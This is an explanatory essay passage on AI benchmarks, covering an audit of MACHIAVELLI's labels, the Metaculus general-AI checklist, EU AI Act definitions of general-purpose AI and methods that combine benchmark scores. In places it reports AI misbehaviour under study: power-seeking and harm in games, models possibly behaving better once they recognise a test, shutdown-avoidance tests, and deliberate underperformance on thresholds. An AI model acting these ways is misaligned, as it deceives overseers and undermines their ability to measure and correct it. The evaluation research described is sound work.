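Guo and colleagues found more serious problems when they examined four sets of questions based on MACHIAVELLI. Each question gives a scene and only two options, and a label marks the one with more violations or more power-seeking. Some labels look absurd. In one question, "I'm ready." counts as more power-seeking than "How should I sabotage the mission?" In another, taking a nap in a quiet spot counts as worse than pretending to be a rich person on a guest list.

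These labels may accurately record what happens next in the story, but a player who couldn't have foreseen those events has not shown a desire for power by causing them. Saying "I'm ready", for example, might start a mission that makes the character powerful. The problem affects some agents more than others. An agent with 50,000 training steps in a game can learn where each choice leads, while a language model playing for the first time can only go by the text. Some of the harm in Llama 2's score was probably accidental.

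The labels are not arbitrary, however. Guo and colleagues asked their detector, a commercial model called Jev, how bad each option looked, and used its answers to predict which of another model's choices carried each label. The predictions scored 0.92 for harm and 0.84 for power, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wording of an option is usually a fair guide to whether it is harmful, and a somewhat poorer guide to whether it brings power.

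The order of the options caused a different problem. Llama-3.2-3B, another small model from Meta, chose option B 75% to 78% of the time. It picked the option labelled as worse in 71% to 76% of cases when that option was B, but in only 16% to 26% when it was A. A model that ignored the text and chose B three-quarters of the time would get almost the same results. If the worse option were A and B equally often, Llama-3.2-3B would choose it in 43% to 51% of cases, which could be misread as power-seeking about half the time.

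About a fifth of the 1,100 questions also contained template variables that the game software should have filled in. For example, one option was to keep a name, but it showed "player_dice_4" instead of the name.

In Guo and colleagues' audit, one person classified the problems, without a second reader checking the decisions, and looked mainly at cases where the detector disagreed with the labels. The audit therefore can't give an error rate for all 572,000 scenes. Position bias might also be weaker in larger models or in full games, where the lists vary in length. But the puzzling labels come from the same annotations that testers use to score full games, so at least some of those problems must also occur there.

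### Fictional stakes and recognisable tests

A language model that chooses to poison a fictional king may be following the conventions of the genre, just as many people who would never steal play thieves in games. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a real company's accounts. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that games do not fully capture the complexity or consequences of real decisions.

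The opposite error is also possible, because a model that recognises a moral test may behave better than it would elsewhere. MACHIAVELLI has been public since 2023, so newer models may have read about it or seen its scenes in their training data. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests conduct in 1,535 scenarios built on game theory, provides some evidence that leading models can recognise the test behind a story. They were very accurate at naming the type of game that a scenario represented, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other but do best jointly if both cooperate. This doesn't show that recognising the game changes what the models do.

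Fiction and test recognition shift the score in opposite directions, and there is no obvious way to tell from the score how large either effect is. Testers could learn something by presenting the same choice once as a story and once as an ordinary work task. The MACHIAVELLI score exaggerates the danger if a model steals only in the story, and understates it if the model steals only in the work task.

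### Missing scores and newer tests

Research papers do not seem to report full-game MACHIAVELLI scores for any of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The benchmark's creators used GPT-4 in 2023. Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with Llama 2 7B, also from 2023, so that others could reproduce their work without a closed model. The models that Guo and colleagues tested in 2026 are newer, but they have at most 7 billion parameters and answered two-option questions instead of playing the games. Llama 2's near-random play is therefore a poor guide to how a current leading model would play.

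The benchmark may not have separated models very well even when it was new. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that the chat models it compared scored similarly, although more capable models tended to do somewhat worse.

Developers and researchers now tend to test each kind of misconduct with its own benchmark, and to add longer simulated conversations or tasks. One example, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve a model's scores on public benchmarks without making it much less capable.

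A model can improve on the benchmarks used in its training without behaving better anywhere else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore checked the trained models on a benchmark that the agents had not used, and with multi-turn behavioural audits. In such an audit, a tester or another AI system typically plays a user, responds to what the model does and gradually creates an opportunity to misbehave. The model writes its own replies rather than choosing from a list, so it can refuse, ask questions or devise its own plan. The best methods reduced misconduct on these checks too.

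MACHIAVELLI has a small place in this newer work. Guo and colleagues took their benchmarks from the collection that Chen, Wen and Kirchner assembled, whose power-seeking tests include three of the two-option sets. These questions are quick and cheap to run, but they leave out MACHIAVELLI's main advantage over an ordinary questionnaire, the long stories in which an early choice can have consequences many scenes later.

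Free-form tests avoid the fixed list but need a judge for the replies, often another AI model. Guo and colleagues compared two such judges on 30 responses from InstrumentalEval, a test of whether models pursue goals such as avoiding shutdown. The judges' agreement was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one scenario, two responses both finished the pending tasks before shutting down, but a judge marked one as misconduct and the other as acceptable. Newer tests thus avoid some of MACHIAVELLI's labelling problems but have problems of their own.

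### A check on conduct across social situations

MMLU, MATH and APPS don't test how a model treats other people, so a model could do very well on all three and still lie to a customer whenever a lie would close a sale. MACHIAVELLI complements them by placing an agent among other characters in many different settings, where it can benefit at their expense. It can help show whether good conduct in one setting carries over to others. Separate results for each game would show this better than an average, which could hide that an agent behaves well in a comedy but terribly in a war story.

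A harm score is almost no evidence of how general a system is. An agent that acts at random scores 100 by definition, close to the 106 of the skilled agent trained with a penalty. Points measure ability, but the trained agents' points are poor evidence of breadth because each copy had practised the one game it was tested on. A single agent that earned 30% of the points in every game, without having seen any of them before, would be much better evidence. Llama 2 played without practice and barely beat random play. If a current model played unfamiliar games well, its harm score would also be easier to interpret, because incompetence would no longer be a likely explanation for good behaviour.

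## Score thresholds in forecasts and law as definitions of general AI

Forecasters and regulators often need a yes-or-no answer on whether an AI system is general, and a single benchmark score can't give one. Some of them choose several very different tests, set a pass mark for each, and call a system general once it passes them all. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, defines the "first general AI system" this way. In October 2026, its forecasters' median date for such a system was 8 November 2030. That date depends heavily on tests that nobody seems to have run on the latest models.

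Passing a whole checklist is harder than passing any one test on it. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions by a certain year. If the conditions are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice, a system that meets one condition is more likely to meet the others, so its chance of meeting all four would probably be between 41% and 80%. If one condition is likely to be met much later than the rest, a forecast for the whole list may be mostly a forecast for that condition.

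### The four conditions on Metaculus

The question opened in August 2020, and about 1,900 people have since made forecasts. The first three conditions below come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which records the question's wording as of February 2026. The fourth comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market. APPS did not exist until May 2021, so Metaculus must have added the APPS condition after forecasting began.

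| Area | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio | Apparently untested at this length |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions | No known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects | Probably met by January 2025 |
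| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, whose programs a computer judges by running them on test cases, at the first attempt | Untested on recent leading models, as far as published scores show |

In a Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The test is adversarial if the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 experiment in which people talked to another person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for five minutes and then guessed which was human. The Metaculus condition allows two hours, which gives a determined judge many more chances to identify the machine. A judge might also identify it by asking for something that commercial models are trained to refuse, even though a refusal wouldn't show a lack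 of ability.

The robotics condition differs most from the other benchmarks, because no score on a text-based test shows whether a system can fit small parts together. Developers may connect the system to any suitable robot arms, and one successful assembly meets the condition.

The knowledge condition looks like the easiest, since leading models passed 90% on MMLU by January 2025. But a separate Metaculus question about the same test, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), was still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of January 2026. The question may set a stricter standard than a 90% average, or Metaculus may have been slow to resolve it.

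The programming condition is hard to check because developers have largely stopped reporting APPS scores, so somebody would have to run the test on a recent model. In 2022 Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best scores on the easier APPS problems up to 2025. The question was due to resolve on 31 December 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

It is also unclear what counts as a first attempt. The rule excludes generating several programs and picking the best, but many current coding systems write a draft, run it on the sample cases and correct it before submitting. GPT-4o reached 80.4% on a small sample of interview problems this way, and the rule's wording leaves open whether such a score would count.

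### One system and three ways to settle the question

A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions. According to Manifold, it must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or to name objects and report its progress while building the car. This rules out four specialised programs behind one menu. It is less clear whether it rules out a language model that sends instructions to a separate robot controller, which is a natural way to build such a system.

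The wording preserved there allows three ways to settle the question, whichever comes first:

- Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions.
- The system's developers make a confident and credible statement that it can meet them.
- The question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote.

A system could therefore settle the question without a published APPS score. This makes the missing scores less of an obstacle, but the checklist is also less objective than its exact percentages make it look. The official date would be the day the system and its capabilities were first described in public, so a committee could decide in 2029 that general AI had arrived in 2028.

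### An average can hide a missing subject

The older wording preserved by Manifold also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. By February 2026 Metaculus had dropped this requirement and kept only the 90% average. The exact date and reason for the change are unclear.

The floor made a real difference. Suppose that a system scores 91% in 56 subjects and 34% in the remaining one. Its average is

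(56 × 91 + 34) / 57 = 5,130 / 57 = 90%.

It passes under the newer wording, although 34% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A system that scored 95% in 53 subjects could guess in the other four and still average just over 90%. This is a serious weakness in a measure of breadth, because the test should reveal which subjects a system hasn't mastered.

Whether a system meets the condition can also depend on how its scores are averaged. The condition refers to the mean "across all tasks", which suggests that each subject counts equally. Published MMLU scores usually count each question equally, which gives Professional Law about 11% of the weight. A system that scored 95% in every other subject but guessed at every Professional Law question would pass if averaged by subject (93.8%) but fail if averaged by question (about 87.4%).

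There was still a good reason to drop the floor, though it may not have been the actual one. Experts checked 100 virology questions and found that 33 had wrong official answers, so a perfect virologist would score at most about 67% on that sample. A system could therefore clear a 75% floor in virology only by matching some of the errors. Correcting the questions would have fixed this and kept the check on weak subjects.

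### How the forecast has moved

The median date has moved both earlier and later over the past two years. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

| Date of forecast | Median | 25% chance of arriving before | 25% chance of arriving after |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
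| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 | December 2041 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | – |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – | – |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 |

The median forecast date moved three years later in the twelve months to February 2026, then almost two and a half years earlier by October. Rising MMLU scores can't explain these changes, since leading models had already passed 90% by the start of the period. Forecasters may have changed their minds about robotics or the Turing test. About 400 more people had joined by the end, so some of the movement may come from the change in who was forecasting.

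Metaculus has an easier checklist for the first "weakly general" system. The Decoder reported that the conditions included solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast was then January 2026. The question was still open in October 2026, when the median was 3 September 2027.

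### A similar list in a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a list that falls between the two Metaculus questions. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes its four conditions for "advanced AI". One unified system had to

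- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions across diverse fields with "high competency"
- show "high competency" on interview-level APPS problems
- learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours or less.

The video game replaces the model car, so a system could pass without robotic skill. The game task also limits learning time, which neither MMLU nor APPS does.

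The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while the median for the harder Metaculus question was 2040 at the time. The superforecasters and experts gave later dates even though their list had the easier final condition, a video game rather than a model car. Differences between the groups of forecasters evidently mattered more than the difference between these conditions.

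The tournament also shows how much a forecast depends on the definition. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a certain year. After the tournament, they answered a survey that used two more demanding definitions.

| What the forecast is about | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A system meets the four conditions | Median 2060 | Median 2046 |
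| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2070, cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI transforms the world to a similar degree | 13% | 25% |
| By 2070, world output rises in one year to more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% | 16% |

The superforecasters gave the checklist an even chance of being met by 2060, but gave AI that could replace human labour only a 13% chance by 2070. The comparison isn't exact, because between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered the checklist question, while 78 answered the survey, which offered no reward for accuracy. The survey also began as the tournament ended, in the months around ChatGPT's release, and this later timing should have raised its estimates if it had any effect. The gap is so large that most of it probably reflects the difference between the definitions.

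### Whether passing the list would mean general AI

This gap supports a common objection to checklists, that their detailed conditions describe something much less impressive than the title. The Decoder explained AGI to readers of the Metaculus forecasts as "human-like" intelligence that can flexibly solve challenging tasks. A system that met the four conditions might still be unable to run a small business or learn an unfamiliar job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives the example of a rigid model that passes even though it can't develop new capabilities for itself. Traders there put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but only seven people had taken part, so the figure is weak evidence.

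Forecasters may also base their answers on a question's title instead of its conditions. If half of them imagine a machine that can do any office job and the other half imagine one that can build a model Ferrari, the median of their answers is not a forecast for either machine.

Supporters of the checklist can reply that its tests were chosen to be very different from one another, so a single system that could converse for two hours, handle small parts, answer professional exam questions and write programs could presumably do many other things as well. This is a reasonable expectation for a system that was not trained specially for those tests. But the conditions for the harder question do not ban such training, and a developer could train a system on model cars as easily as on multiple-choice questions.

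A forecast needs an outcome that people can check. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer than a score threshold to what most readers have in mind. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and called for clearer milestones. A broad definition alone would not have settled a bet between them.

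Pass marks can be checked, which is a good argument for having them, but it doesn't show that these four tests are the right ones. A forecast of November 2030 is easier to defend as a date for meeting the Metaculus conditions than as a date for general AI.

### Draft definitions in European law

An imprecise definition does little harm in a forecasting question, but a legal definition determines which companies have to follow the rules. European lawmakers faced this problem while drafting the AI Act. Many of its rules depended on a system's purpose, which is identifiable for a program that sorts job applications but not for a chatbot that can be used for almost anything.

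In 2022, the Council of the European Union proposed defining general-purpose AI as systems intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions or detecting patterns. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that this might even include linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits a straight line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% weren't sure.

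Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed defining a system as general-purpose if it scored above a set percentage on an official European test suite for generality. Since no such suite existed, he suggested in the meantime counting the tasks a system could foreseeably carry out without substantial modification, with ten tasks from an official list as a possible threshold.

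### Four approaches to general-purpose AI

Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose. They wanted a practical method that applied to images and robots as well as language and would not soon become outdated.

| Approach | What regulators would look at | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many distinct tasks the system can do | Deciding what counts as one task |
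| Performance | How well it does them | Choosing the tests and pass marks |
| Adaptability | How easily it learns new tasks | A system may adapt well to some kinds of task and badly to others |
| Emergence | Whether new abilities appear as systems of its kind grow larger | Nobody can reliably identify these abilities in advance |

The number of tasks an AI system can do depends on the list used to count them. O\*NET, a database of American occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into some 300 broader work activities. The list of task statements treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks. The same chatbot might do thousands of tasks by one list and dozens by the other. Similarly, MMLU could count as 57 tasks or as one. Any list would also need regular updates as new products created new kinds of work.

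A count of tasks also doesn't measure how well the system does them. Uuk and colleagues point out that a basic autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, though badly. The performance approach addresses this by requiring the system to do its tasks well enough to matter. It is the closest of the four approaches to the Metaculus checklist and has the same weakness, which is that someone must choose the tests and defend each pass mark.

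Adaptability is arguably closer to what people mean by a general system. A face-recognition program can't do anything useful without an image, and its training limits which other objects it can recognise. A language model can often do a new task given a few examples or only an instruction. In 2022 researchers improved some models' reasoning just by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

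This approach also prevents a developer from making a general model look narrow by putting it in a narrow product. AI Dungeon was a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, but with the right prompts, players could use GPT-3's other abilities through it. A regulator who looked only at the game's stated purpose would have missed those abilities.

Emergence is the weakest of the four as a legal test. A model with 100 billion parameters may do a task that a similar model with 1 billion can't do at all, and by 2022 researchers had listed more than 100 such cases in language models. Uuk and colleagues consider an emergent ability good evidence of generality, but they don't think the lack of one proves that a system is narrow.

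Some apparent jumps may also come from strict scoring, which can make a modest improvement in a model's reliability look like a sudden new ability. If a program must pass 20 test cases and has an independent 90% chance of passing each, it passes all 20 about 12% of the time. If the chance per case rises to 99%, it passes all 20 about 82% of the time.

### Meeting one threshold or all of them

Uuk and colleagues propose that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, though they say regulators would do best to consider all four together. Metaculus requires a system to pass every test. The first rule can count a narrow system as general, while the second can exclude a general system that fails a single test.

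Suppose a narrow system has a 10% chance of passing each of four thresholds, and a general system has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, the chances are as follows.

| System | Passes at least one | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 34% | 0.01% |
| General | 99.99% | 66% |

The first rule would impose unnecessary duties on many makers of narrow systems, while the second would miss a third of general systems. A forecaster who wants to avoid announcing general AI too early has reason to prefer the second. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous system may prefer the first, if the thresholds are high enough to exclude most narrow systems.

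A company that wants to be first to announce general AI will try to pass the tests, but one that wants to avoid regulation may try to fail them. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could deliberately fall short of thresholds based on the number of tasks or on standardised tests. If the pass mark were 90% on MMLU, a company whose model could score 91% would only need it to get another 1% or 2% of the questions wrong, which would be very hard to distinguish from genuine errors.

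### Computing power as a proxy in the final Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition combines the quantity and performance approaches, but the Act sets no threshold for how many tasks a model must perform or how well it must perform them.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore use a proxy: how much computing power went into training the model and whether it can produce certain kinds of output, such as text, speech, images or video. A developer can estimate the computing power before testing the model, and can't reduce it by having the model give wrong answers. But computing power doesn't measure the range of things a model can do. A very large model built only to transcribe speech would produce text and still be narrow, and better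 training methods could make a smaller model more general than a larger one.

The Act uses benchmarks at a later step, when the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category with stricter duties. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's size, training data, computing power and number of users. The evaluations can cover how many tasks the model does without further training and how well it learns new ones, so two of the four approaches reappear here. By this step, the law has already classified the model as general-purpose, and a high score is evidence of how much risk it poses.

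## Combining many scores into one measure of general capability

A checklist like the one on Metaculus sets a separate pass mark for each test. Researchers can instead combine the scores into a single number, but this makes sense only if the tests have something in common, as they seem to. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and in several sets of results a single dimension accounts for between half and four-fifths of the variation in scores. That dimension could reflect a general ability, the computing power used in training, or developers all training for much the same tasks, and it is hard to tell which.

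### Predicting one score from another

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56, on a scale where 1 means two sets of scores rise exactly in step, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises. MMLU and MATH had a correlation of 0.85, although MMLU mostly tests recall and MATH requires several steps of working.

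The square of the correlation between two scores gives the share of the variation in one that the other can predict. MMLU scores therefore predicted about 72% of the variation in MATH scores (0.85²). For a pair of tasks with the average correlation, the share is only 31%. A model's score on one test is thus a fair guide to its score on a related test, but a much weaker guide to its scores on most others.

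Several tests together should give a better estimate of general capability than one. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that problems peculiar to one benchmark, such as wrong official answers, matter less when many benchmarks measure the same ability. This works when the errors are unrelated. But if a model was trained on the questions from ten benchmarks, all ten scores will be too high, and so will their average.

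### Principal component analysis step by step

Ren and colleagues wanted to know whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability, so they first needed a capability score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every test now has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others.
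3. Find the weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. These weights are the first principal component, the direction in which the models differ most.
4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by the weights and add them up.

With n tests, standardised scores z and weights w, a model's capability score is

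w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ.

Here is an invented example with four models and two tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Knowledge, standardised | Mathematics, standardised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | −1.34 | −1.26 | −1.84 |
| B | 50% | 20% | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| C | 70% | 50% | 0.45 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| D | 90% | 40% | 1.34 | 0.63 | 1.40 |

With two positively correlated tests, both weights are always 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model C is better at mathematics, but D has a slightly higher combined score. The two standardised columns have a total variance of 2, and the combined scores have a variance of 1.85, so the first component explains about 92% of the variation. The other 8% comes from models being relatively better at one test than at the other.

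Ren and colleagues' twelve tests included MMLU, MATH, and tests of common sense, logic, medical knowledge and school science. None tested coding, so the analysis provides no evidence about APPS. One component explained 78.3% of the variation in scores among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which have had further training for conversation.

The resulting scores are relative to the group of models tested, with zero as the group's average. Mixtral 8x22B, the highest-scoring chat model, got 4.85, and the smallest version of Qwen1.5 got −7.56. Both would have scored lower in a stronger group.

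MMLU's correlation with the combined score was 0.83 among chat models and 0.93 among base models. MATH's was 0.62 among chat models, by far the lowest of the twelve tests, and 0.84 among base models. MATH is therefore a poorer substitute for the combined score than MMLU, but it probably also measures more that the other tests miss. All these correlations are somewhat inflated because each test contributed to the combined score.

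### Where the 70.8% comes from

The 70.8% is very nearly another way of stating the average correlation. If every pair among n tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between the capability tests for chat models. If every pair of the twelve tests had that correlation, the first principal component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%, of the variance in scores, which is almost exactly what they found. With twelve uncorrelated tests, it would explain 1/12, or about 8%. The component therefore conveniently summarizes the correlations but provides no independent evidence of why the tests are correlated.

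The correlation between two tests also depends on which models are compared. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a shared part with variance V and a part specific to that test with variance 1. The correlation is then V/(V + 1). In a group that runs from very weak to very strong models, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among a few leading models of similar strength, V might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of only 0.33. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion to well over 100 billion parameters, so their result is good evidence that MMLU can separate a tiny model from a huge one, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the five best models of a given month.

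These models are also far from a random sample. Eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen1.5 family, whose members probably differ more in size than in how their developers trained them. Including many such closely related models makes it more likely that size will be the main difference in the data.

### MACHIAVELLI and the capability score

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' rankings by capability score with their rankings on safety tests. They reversed the scoring where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. "Utility" in the table is presumably MACHIAVELLI's measure of harm to other characters, reversed.

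| MACHIAVELLI measure | Correlation, 26 chat models | Correlation, 27 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Power | −46.1% | −54.3% |
| Violations | −53.0% | +8.3% |

The correlation was −0.499 (−49.9%), so the more capable chat models tended to do more harm, gain more power and commit more violations.

A MACHIAVELLI safety score cannot serve as a measure of capability, because weaker models tend to score better. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because lying or stealing would then raise a model's capability score, and a highly capable model that behaved well would look weak.

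The relationship is also too weak to be useful. A correlation of −0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in rankings, and with 26 models the true figure could plausibly range from about −0.14 to −0.74. The correlation for violations disappears among base models. The correlations also use rankings, so they don't show how far apart the scores are. Ren and colleagues found little difference between models' MACHIAVELLI scores, so even a perfect correlation could be based on tiny gaps.

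ETHICS, another safety test used by Ren and colleagues, had a correlation of +82.2% with capability among chat models. It tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations, whereas MACHIAVELLI records how a model acts in games. More capable models were evidently better at recognising moral considerations but did not behave better in the games. This fits the distinction between capability and propensity, but Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that every test of propensity will be unrelated to capability.

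### Three studies of hidden factors

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, is a close relative of principal component analysis. It assumes that

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of test scores, f its hidden abilities or "factors", L a table of how strongly each ability affects each test, and e whatever is peculiar to each test, including error. Principal component analysis has no separate term for error.

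Kearns compares Burnell and colleagues' study with two from 2024, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. Ruan's team used principal component analysis, and the other two teams used factor analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of language tests | Three factors, which explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
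| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard | One general factor, which explains 65.6%, and one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | A first component that explains about 80%; the first three explain 96.7% |

Burnell and colleagues call their three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning, and conclude that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". Much of their apparent disagreement with the other studies comes from their method. They rotated their factors to match clusters of similar tasks, which spreads the shared variation among several factors instead of collecting it in one. The factors were also correlated with one another, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, for example.

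Burnell and colleagues have fairly weak evidence for three separate abilities. Their factor model scored 0.70 on a standard measure of fit to the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor may also depend heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. A second statistical method that handles small samples better produced similar factors, but it used the same 29 models.

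These two unusual models may also explain some odd correlations. If a test measures mathematical ability specifically, its scores should correlate more strongly with other mathematics tests than with unrelated tests. As expected, MATH had a correlation of 0.96 with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and only 0.20 with a test of judging whether film reviews are positive. But its correlation with BBQ, a test of social bias, was 0.90, higher than its correlation with MMLU. It would be hard to argue from these data alone that MATH measures something specifically mathematical.

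The study's strongest sign of separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask. Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If a single ability determined every score, the two should have risen or fallen together.

Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models, after removing redundant ones from a set of 3,862. They expected to find separate abilities like those in theories of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure didn't fit the results. Instead, a general factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", affected every test. Its average loading, or strength of connection with a test, was 0.81. The factor would explain about 66% of the variation in scores on a test with that loading. Their study is much stronger evidence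 for a shared factor than Burnell and colleagues' because it had twenty times as many models and a good statistical fit.

Ruan and colleagues were more interested in prediction than in naming abilities. They treated each model's capabilities as rising in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), with a separate line for each model family. They then used weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would perform on difficult tasks outside the original seven benchmarks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts alone, which is a good practical argument for combining scores, whatever the combined score measures.

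### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, or some way to fill the gaps, but developers rarely run old tests on new models and can't always run new tests on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using overlaps between tests. If models A and B have both taken an old test, and B and C have both taken a newer one, A and C can be compared through B. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

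The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, including MMLU, the hardest level of MATH and SWE-bench Verified, but not APPS or MACHIAVELLI. A full table would have 6,802 scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324, or about 19%. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the slope, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the formula from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Because only the gap between C and D matters, the researchers fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

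With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 6 | 99.8% |

On a test with a slope of 1, the first two units of capability above the test's difficulty add 38 percentage points to the score, the next two add 10, and the two after that add less than 2. This is why a saturated test is nearly useless for comparing models. Saturation also magnifies errors. A rise from 48% to 52% on this test corresponds to 0.16 units of capability, but a rise from 94% to 98% corresponds to 1.14. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference of 1.05. Rewording the prompt typically changed MMLU scores by 4 or 5 points, so near the top of the scale, a change that trivial could look like a bigger gain than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

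The curve is flat at the bottom too, so a very hard benchmark can't distinguish weak models from one another. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. MMLU scores start at about 25% because of guessing and stop at about 95% to 97% because of faulty questions. If a perfect model scored 96%, the formula with a slope of 1 would place it only 3.2 units above the test's difficulty, even if it were far more capable. Other benchmarks can correct this if they are hard enough and enough models have taken them.

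The published index uses a different scale from the paper. According to two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The points have no natural meaning, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing them with jumps between familiar models. The 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra are about 70% of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

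### How well the index predicts other results

One way to check a combined score is to compare it with a measure that didn't go into it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained about 85% of the variation in time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%.

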